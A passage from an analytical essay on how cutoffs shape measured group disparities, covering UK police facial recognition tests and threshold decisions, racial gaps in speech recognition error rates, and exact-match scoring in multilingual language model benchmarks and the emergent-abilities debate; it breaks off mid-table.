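The police database uses an algorithm from Cognitec, a face-recognition company. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm on photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. The researchers added one custody-style photograph of each person to about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. They ran 3,513 mated searches, using other photographs of the same people, and 3,914 non-mated searches, for which they removed the person's custody-style photograph.

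With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It came second in two, one for a white woman and one for a Black woman, and in the remaining search the software couldn't process the photograph, which was of a Black man. The groups hardly differ by this measure. But without a threshold, the software returns its closest faces even when the right person is absent, so every non-mated search produces false candidates.

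The next table shows the share of non-mated searches that returned a false match at each of five thresholds. The last two columns compare Black women, who had the highest rates at all but the strictest threshold, with white women.

| Threshold | All searches | Black women | White women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
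| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 points | Undefined |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | Undefined |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in percentage points shrinks by more than four-fifths while the ratio grows twentyfold. Two bell curves produce this pattern when a cutoff moves into the tail. Scanlan recommends using each pair of rates to estimate the distance between the curves. Here, that distance is 1.6 standard deviations at 0.70 and 0.75, and 1.8 at 0.80. These estimates are rough because the best score out of 180,000 need not follow a normal curve. But they suggest that the software finds strangers who resemble a Black woman far more easily than strangers who resemble a white woman, and that this difference changes little with the threshold.

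### How much 60 people can show

The ratio at 0.80, which newspapers have reported as "almost 100 times", is the least certain number in the table. If the searches were spread evenly over the 401 people, about 800 searches used photographs of white women, and 0.1% of 800 is roughly one false match. One more would have halved the ratio, and with none the ratio would have been undefined.

The National Physical Laboratory gives standard errors for false positives only at a threshold of 0.80. For all white subjects, the false positive rate at that threshold is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. The rate and its standard error are equal when a single person accounts for every false positive in the group.

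The rate for Black women is also imprecise, at 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 5% to 15%. The roughly 590 searches for this group used photographs of only 60 women, and a woman who resembles someone in the database in one photograph will probably do so in another. If the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been 1.2 points. The other groups were about as small, with 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 51 Black men, 82 white women and 86 white men.

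The difference between Black and white women is too large for small group sizes to explain, since even 5% is far above 0.1%. Group size matters more when the rates are closer. The gap between Asian men and Asian women changed direction with the threshold. At 0.80, false positives were more common for the men (5.3% against 3.0%), while at 0.75 they were more common for the women (20.9% against 15.8%). However, the standard errors at 0.80 (2.2 for the men and 0.9 for the women) are large enough for chance to explain the difference there.

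### Missed matches at a strict threshold

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group in the test, but the groups differed in how often it found a person who was in the database.

| Threshold | All | Asian | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
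| 0.85 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the standard errors are 0.6 for Asian subjects, 1.0 for white subjects and 1.8 for Black subjects. The software missed 17% of matches for Black men and 1% for Asian men. Its better performance on Asian subjects than on either other group is well established. The difference between white and Black subjects has a p-value of 0.033. The researchers did not correct for making three comparisons, and with that correction the difference would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

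The two tables suggest that the causes differ between groups. Asian faces get higher scores than white faces, both when two photographs show the same person and when they show different people. This is a shift in the scores, like the AI judges' higher ratings for answers in Hindi. A stricter threshold for Asian faces would largely cancel it. At 0.85, their false positive rate is 0.2% and their true positive rate is 99.2%, close to the 0.04% and 98.7% for white faces at 0.80.

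Changing the threshold cannot make the software as accurate for Black faces as it is for white faces. At 0.85, its false positive rate for Black faces is 0.6% and its true positive rate is 96.8%, both worse than for white faces at 0.80. Lowering the threshold would increase false positives, and raising it would miss more true matches. The software is worse at telling Black faces apart, and only a better algorithm can fix that.

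The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false positive may lead police to an innocent person. A false negative leaves a suspect unidentified, which harms the victim and anyone the suspect goes on to hurt. The gaps at 0.80 and 0.90 can therefore harm different people even within the same group. For example, a Black man whom the software misses avoids a police inquiry, but a Black victim of his may get no justice.

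### Who ends up in the list

Who appears in the results also depends on whose faces the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its non-mated searches as if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. The table compares that mix, calculated from the arrest numbers, with the mix among the top candidates.

| Group | Share of searches | Top candidates, no threshold | Top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
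|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Applying the threshold makes the list's demographic makeup less like that of the people the police are looking for. It also makes the list much shorter, because only 13% of these searches return anyone at 0.70. Out of 1,000 searches, the number with a white man as the top candidate falls from 470 to about 38, and the number with a Black woman from 40 to about 12. The threshold makes everyone safer, but white men gain the most.

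These percentages come from a test database with equal numbers of images from each of the six groups. The real database presumably holds far more white men, so more of its false candidates will be white men. It is also about a hundred times larger, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike, and false positives at any given threshold should be more common than in the test.

### One month at a higher threshold

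The Home Office had some warning of these differences in 2022, when it tested an updated version of the search and found seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false positives for women than for men. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after the National Physical Laboratory's draft findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The higher threshold much reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

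In documents that Wilding and Boffey quote, the council described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and a "once effective tactic" that now gave results "of limited benefit". The police lead for the database later said, in a statement published by DESIblitz, that the decision to go back was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

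Raising the threshold cut the return rate by three quarters, from 56% to 14%, but the share of correct leads lost may have been much smaller. Suppose that police images behaved like the test images, that the higher threshold was 0.90, and that everything it returned was correct. It would have found about 92% of the people who were in the database, so a 14% return rate means that about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of them, and the other 41 searches per hundred that produced results would have returned only strangers. The higher threshold would therefore have lost about one correct lead per hundred searches.

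The forces may still have been right. The test used sharp photographs, mostly of people facing the camera, whereas a still from a shop's security camera may be blurred and taken from above. A poor image tends to lower the score for the right person, so a high threshold could have removed many correct matches. Neither the council nor the Home Office has published how many of the lost matches were correct. Following up a sample of that month's searches would have provided much of the evidence needed to judge whether the reversal was justified.

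The Home Office and the council also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office summary gives the true positive rate at the police's setting as "over 99%". In the laboratory's test, the rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the setting was probably 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten non-mated searches for a Black woman returned a false match.

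### The official reply

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025. In its summary, it acknowledges that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups, but "in a limited set of circumstances". That description is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's figures if the police used a threshold of 0.80 or lower, because the differences appear at those settings. The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine each possible match and look for other evidence before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance after learning of the bias.

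Human checks reduce the number of mistakes, but they can't be expected to remove the gap between groups, because officers see only the faces that the software returns. If it returns more wrong faces for one group, officers have more chances to make a mistake about that group, even if they judge every pair of photographs equally well. The task is also hard, because the wrong faces that clear a high threshold are the closest lookalikes among 19 million images.

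One arrest shows how the defence can fail. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested a man after face-recognition software flagged him as a possible suspect. The force wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but ruled out racial profiling on the grounds that officers had made their own assessment of the images. According to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because a wrongly arrested person may never learn what led to the arrest.

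Outside the police, the delay in publishing drew as much criticism as the bias. According to a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first knew of the bias in October 2024 and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the last week of November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing for the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, described a "concerning in-built bias".

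### A replacement that made no errors

The Home Office had by then bought a new algorithm from Idemia, another face-recognition company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same 401 people. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The right person scored at least 3,981 in every mated search and no stranger scored more than 3,051, so any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 separated all correct matches from all false ones for every group.

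Differences appeared only when the researchers moved the threshold outside that range.

| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women | True positives, Asian | True positives, white | True positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | 15.6% | 7.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,010 | 9.1% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,343 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,052 to 3,981 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
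| 7,727 | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 8,640 | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 89.7% | 85.1% |

By the same calculation, Black and white women are between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations apart here, an improvement on the gap of at least 1.6 under Cognitec's algorithm. But Black women still get the most false positives, and at strict thresholds the software still finds Asian people most reliably and Black people least reliably.

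A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The ministry's written summary says only that the algorithm "can be used at settings" without significant differences. The summary is the accurate version, because the National Physical Laboratory found significant differences in true positives at a threshold of 7,727, both between Asian people and everyone else and between men and women.

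Significance is also a lenient standard in a test this small. At 2,010, the false positive rates for Black and white women have standard errors of 2.3 and 1.2 points, so the difference of 5.9 points is more than twice its standard error of 2.6 and would be significant if only those two groups were compared. The researchers tested all six groups of sex and ethnicity together and got a p-value of 0.068. Testing them together is reasonable, because the largest of many differences will often look significant by chance. But under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a test with fewer people is less likely to detect a real difference.

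The perfect results are partly a ceiling effect, because the test was too easy to show how the groups differ. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold. With poor images, some correct matches could score below 3,500, and the groups could differ in how often that happens.

The size of the database also matters. The non-mated searches involved about 700 million comparisons, the same number as 37 searches of the real database. If comparisons were independent, finding no false matches in 37 searches would be compatible with false matches in up to 8% of searches. A test with blurred images and several million references would show much more reliably whether a threshold without errors exists in practice.

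### The inspection of 2026

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine the use of face searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of them.

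Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches stored images. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did too little further checking before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's defence, which relied on human checks to protect the public from that bias.

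The inspectors also reported that some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which could affect the scores. Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, replied that policing remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

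*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by the face-comparison software vendor CaraComp, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the brief change of threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same searches. The 74% figure does not measure how many of the candidates were the right person.

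A week before the inspectorate reported, the Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog could start by publishing the threshold in use and the share of matches in each group that later proved correct.

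## Speech recognition: average errors and unusable transcripts

Speech recognition software turns speech into text for uses such as subtitles, medical dictation and voice assistants. Researchers score it by how many words it gets wrong, which measures the quality of the software, not the speaker. An average error rate doesn't show how many transcripts are too poor to use, and counting those requires a cutoff.

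### Counting wrong words

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a human one:

WER = (S + D + I)/N.

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose someone says "please tell her that the meeting moved to nine tomorrow", and the software writes "please tell her the meeting has moved to five tomorrow". It left out "that", added "has" and replaced "nine" with "five". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 0.3, or 30%. The first two errors are harmless, and the third could make someone miss the meeting, but all three count equally. Because added words count as errors, the WER can exceed 1.

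### When a transcript stops being useful

Munteanu, Baecker and Penn (2006) had 48 people answer questions about recorded webcasts with no transcript, a perfect one, or one with a word error rate (WER) of 25% or 45%. They concluded that transcripts were usable at a WER of 25% or below and unsatisfactory at 45%. But people's performance declined steadily as errors increased, with no point at which transcripts suddenly became useless.

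The cutoff is clearer when people have an alternative to using the software's transcript. A11y Paradise's *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* summarises two experiments, with 160 and 16 participants, on how long people take to produce an accurate transcript. Correcting the software's version was faster than typing from scratch only if its WER was below about 30%. Other uses would have other cutoffs. A doctor dictating a dose can tolerate hardly any errors, far fewer than someone searching a recording for a name.

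Poor transcripts can also distort judgments about the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to assess tutors' teaching from transcripts. The software rated the quality of Black tutors' teaching talk higher than that of white tutors when people had made the transcripts, but not when machines had. The machine transcripts were less accurate for Black tutors.

### Five companies' systems in 2020

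The best-known comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 snippets of speech from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched them by the speaker's age and gender and by length. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the software has changed so much.

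Every system made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. The researchers also averaged the five systems' error rates for each snippet and counted the snippets with an average of 0.5 or above.

| Measure | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio, larger to smaller |
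|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Snippets with a WER of at least 0.5 | 23% | 1.6% | 21 points | 14 |
| Snippets with a WER below 0.5 | 77% | 98.4% | 21 points | 1.3 |

Koenecke and colleagues write that, in this sense, the disparities are "even larger" than the averages indicate. They are larger when measured by the ratio of unusable snippets, but smaller when measured by the ratio of usable ones. The ratio of 14 is imprecise because only about 34 of the white speakers' snippets (1.6%) were unusable. If the snippets were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 10 to 20. The real range is wider because snippets from the same speaker tend to have similar error rates.

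### Why the ratio rises from 1.8 to 14

The cutoff of 0.5 is 0.15 above the average error rate for Black speakers and 0.31 above the average for white speakers. It is therefore much further into the tail for white speakers, where the ratio between the two groups' shares of snippets above the cutoff grows quickly. The published standard errors imply that error rates also vary more for Black speakers, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.14 for white speakers. Normal curves with these averages and standard deviations would put 21% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.3% of white speakers' snippets above 0.5, close to the real figures.

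Dialect probably explains much of the extra variation. A linguist counted features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" in "he a pastor", in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets. These features were most common in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, less common in Washington, DC, and rarest in Rochester, New York. The median error rates followed the same order, at 0.38, 0.31 and 0.20. The Rochester rate was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The average of 0.35 for Black speakers therefore includes some whom the software transcribed almost as accurately as white speakers and others whom it transcribed far less accurately.

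The errors were also concentrated in particular snippets, with 23% of snippets having a WER of 0.5 or more. Snippets averaged about 50 words, and if each word had the same independent 35% chance of being wrong, only about 2% of 50-word snippets would have a WER that high.

Snippet length also affects the share of transcripts that count as unusable. Under the same assumption of independent errors, five-word phrases would reach a WER of 0.5 about 24% of the time with an average WER of 0.35 and 5% of the time with an average of 0.19, a ratio of less than 5. Two studies can therefore report different shares just because one used shorter snippets.

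### Other cutoffs

Koenecke and colleagues present the 0.5 cutoff as an assumption, but Stanford News (2020), the university's news service, called transcripts with that many errors "practically useless". The paper plots the share of snippets above every cutoff but gives exact figures only for 0.5. Outsiders can't easily calculate figures for other cutoffs because the project's code repository, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, includes transcripts only for the Black speakers.

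By the published medians, a cutoff of 0.15 makes half of the transcripts from white speakers in Humboldt County, California, unusable, along with more than half of those from white speakers in Sacramento. Since at least half of the white speakers' transcripts fail, the ratio of the other group's failure rate to theirs can't be more than 2 at that cutoff.

For other cutoffs, the next table gives rough estimates from normal curves fitted to each group's average and its published share at 0.5.

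| Cutoff | Black speakers' snippets above it | White speakers' snippets above it | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 84% | 61% | 23 points | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 34% | 35 points | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 22% | 37 points | 2.7 |
| 0.45 | 31% | 3.6% | 28 points | 8.6 |
| 0.50 (published) | 23% | 1.6% | 21 points | 14 |

The white speakers' error rates cluster more at the low end than they would under a normal curve, so the true ratios may be closer to 3 at a cutoff of 0.25 and 4 at 0.30. Even so, raising the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.50 makes the gap in percentage points much smaller and the ratio several times larger.

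The 0.5 cutoff therefore produces a large ratio but understates how many more Black speakers get a poor transcript by the stricter standards in the two user studies. Black speakers do worse at every cutoff in the table, so the choice of 0.5 does not create the disparity.

The 23% comes from averaging five systems, but most people use one at a time. By the same calculation, with each system's own standard errors, about 40% of Black speakers' snippets would be above 0.5 with Apple's system and about 10% with Microsoft's.

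### Dialect, region and old tapes

The white speakers in the 2020 study all lived in California and the Black speakers in the East. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) attribute the poorer results for African American English to recording quality as well as dialect.

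A modest recording problem would have a large effect on the tail. If poor sound added 0.05 to Black speakers' average error rate, removing it would lower the ratio of averages from 1.8 to 1.6 and the ratio at the 0.5 cutoff from 14 to about 10.

Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 pairs of identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and most systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. Wording therefore can't explain that gap, though differences in recording quality might.

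Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided both problems by using consistent, high-quality recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest. They tested the 2022 versions of four companies' systems. The average WER was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (members of a Native American people) and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

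The gap between Black and white speakers was much smaller than in the 2020 study, but the task was also easier because people read single words inside the phrase "write ... today" instead of talking freely. This study gives only average error rates, and with four speakers in each group, the share of speakers above a cutoff would mean little.

### What newer studies report

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate that detecting a difference of 0.10 in average WER requires about 35 speakers per group, if speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. By the same formula, a difference of 0.05, like the one between Black and white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, would require about 140 speakers per group. Recording each person for longer doesn't make up for having too few speakers, because error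 rates still vary from person to person.

Herron and colleagues analyzed Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. Error rates were about twice as high for men as for women, but the men were much more likely to be Black. When the researchers compared people who differed in only one recorded characteristic, the gender gap disappeared but the gap between Black and white speakers remained.

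They plot how error rates vary between speakers, which is more than most studies do, but they don't report the share of speakers above a cutoff. They also exclude speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the average, reasoning that something peculiar to the individual may be responsible. This makes the averages more stable, but it would be a mistake when counting unusable transcripts, because the excluded speakers are the most likely to get them.

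In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. They compared the standard accent in each dataset with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. *Voice of India* (2026), however, found only small differences in average WER between men and women and between income groups. Neither comparison counted unusable transcripts.

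Better software can also increase the ratio between two groups' average error rates without widening the gap. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two dialect features: leaving out "is" or "are", and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with either feature. If a new system lowered both averages from the 2020 study by 0.14, to 0.21 and 0.05, the gap would still be 0.16, but the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 4.2.

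### A wider gap with a smaller ratio

The opposite can happen when software gets worse. Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning (removing) some of its layers. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of each speech model that processes sound, retrained the part that connects it to a language model, and tested each version on Fair-Speech. The table gives results for their largest model.

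| Layers removed | All speakers' WER | Black speakers' WER | Asian speakers' WER | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 points | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

Removing eight layers nearly doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers' error rates but slightly reduced the ratio. The error rate rose by 23.8 points for Black speakers and 12.8 for Asian speakers, but the Asian speakers' increase was slightly larger relative to their starting rate. These are averages with no cutoff, so evaluators still have to choose between a gap and a ratio even without cutoffs. Kolluri and colleagues report both, and use the error rate of the worst-served group as their main measure. That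 measure seems right for a developer deciding whether to release the smaller model, because a better ratio does not help people whose transcripts have become much worse.

They also treat a model as usable if its average WER for all speakers is 40% or lower. With six layers removed, the model has an average WER of 32.0% and still counts as usable, although the average for Black speakers is 42.8%. But even a group's own average doesn't show how many of its transcripts are usable. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and home-care patients, Amazon's general-purpose system had an average WER of 59% and a median of 39%. At least half of the results would therefore meet a 40% standard, even though the average does not.

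### Good averages and ruined transcripts

Newer systems make so few errors on clear speech that comparing groups by the ratio of their average error rates can favour the worst system. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on Fair-Speech and another collection of recordings. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an average WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers, a ratio of 3.0. Wav2Vec2, the oldest type of model they tested, had the smallest ratio between its worst- and best-served groups, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%.

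Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio. They give averages with margins of error, but not the share of transcripts with a WER above a cutoff. That share would be particularly useful for their results on OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, which had a WER of 19.0% on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, worse than the 13.2% of a smaller Whisper model. About half of its errors were words it had added. In one case it replaced a sentence about someone called Boyd with "the 1st day of the" repeatedly.

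Failures like this can ruin a few transcripts and leave the rest almost perfect. If one transcript in ten had a WER of 1.5 and the others had 0.05, the average would be 0.195, and 10% of transcripts would be above 0.5. If every transcript had a WER of 0.195, the average would be the same, but none would be above 0.5.

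## Pass marks in tests of language models across languages

Many tests of language models use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The continuous score is the number of wrong tokens, and the test's designers set the cutoff at zero.

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. For an answer of L tokens,

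exact-match rate = pᴸ.

If answers are 50 tokens long and a model gets 99% of tokens right in English and 97% in Hindi, it gets 60.5% of English answers completely right but only 21.8% of Hindi ones. A gap of 2 percentage points in token accuracy becomes a gap of almost 39 points in the share of completely correct answers.

Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in the speech transcripts, and this can greatly raise the share of answers that pass. At 97% accuracy, a 50-token answer contains 1.5 wrong tokens on average. No answer would pass if each had one or two wrong tokens, but 97% would pass if all the errors were in the other 3%.

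### Abilities that appear suddenly

The debate about exact match began with comparisons between models of different sizes, not between languages. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. On some tests, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then did well. If that can happen with any ability, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

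Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring usually creates the jump. They start from the observation that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they write

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), and the chance of getting all L tokens right is exp(−L × loss). When L is large, the chance of getting them all right stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − exp(−loss)), falls gradually over the same range.

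Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens separated the same outputs from the right answer, the improvement was smooth.

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

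The same researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which others had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model rates the correct option most likely and 0 otherwise. The researchers also made an "ability" appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable measure.

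### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. The trend in the probability that the models gave to the correct option, a measure with no cutoff, changed at the same point.

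A second continuous measure, the Brier score, started improving earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so with more than two options it can improve even if the model only spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong ones. Du and colleagues therefore don't treat the early improvement as evidence of ability. This somewhat weakens the case against emergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in another family of models disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score.

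Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer chance as a different explanation for sudden jumps in performance. They trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting point, and tested them on adding longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, some models had learned the method and others had not, with few in between. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its worst token. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

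Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a real language model. They reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, one cluster of models scored near 0% and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. They also found two clusters in the loss.

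Exact-match scoring can therefore make a smooth change look more abrupt than it is, but a continuous score doesn't guarantee a smooth result. The scoring is enough to explain the jump in the arithmetic tests, but not in the exam questions.

### From model sizes to languages

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models rather than languages, so applying their argument to languages is an inference. The argument only requires that a model makes more errors per token in one language than in another. Suppose a developer releases six models, each with half the loss of the one before, and the loss in a second language is always twice the loss in English. The table shows the results for 50-token answers, with gaps calculated before rounding.

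| Model | Tokens right, English | Tokens right, second language | Gap | Answers right, English | Answers right, second language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 67.0% | 14.8 points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 points | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 95.1% | 90.5% | 4.6 points | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 97.5% | 95.1% | 2.4 points | 28.7% | 8.2% | 20.4 points |
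| 5 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 1.2 points | 53.5% | 28.7% | 24.9 points |
| 6 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.6 points | 73.2% | 53.5% | 19.6 points |

The gap in token accuracy shrinks with every release, but the gap in correct answers grows for the first five releases before it starts to shrink. If x is the share of English answers that are right, the second language's share is x², and the gap x − x² is largest, at 25 points, when x is 50%. Someone who saw only exact-match scores would conclude that the developer had neglected the second language for years.

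Answer length also affects pass rates. Citing earlier research, da Silva and Eicher (2026) note in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* that models often use more tokens for text in lower-resource languages, those with little digital text to learn from. If the same answer takes 10 tokens in English and 25 in another language, a model that gets 98% of tokens right in both would get 82% of the English answers entirely right and 60% of the others.

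The findings on real jumps limit this argument, because a change of scoring will not close the gap if a model has not learned a skill at all in some language. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on English and Chinese exam questions began to rise at the same loss, although the training text had four times as much English as Chinese. Chinese is a well-resourced language, though, and the result may not hold for languages with less training text, such as Quechua.

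### Round trips through four languages

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) presents a benchmark that makes it possible to compare pass rates with the scores behind them. It uses 200 English texts, including academic abstracts and slang. Each model translated every text through a sequence of four languages and back into English. There were eight sequences, so each model made 1,600 round trips.

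| Resources | Sequence | Languages, in order |
|---|---|---|
| High | East Asia | Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian |
| High | Central Europe | Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish |
| High | Near East | Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian |
| Medium | North Europe | Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian |
| Medium | Southeast Asia | Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog |
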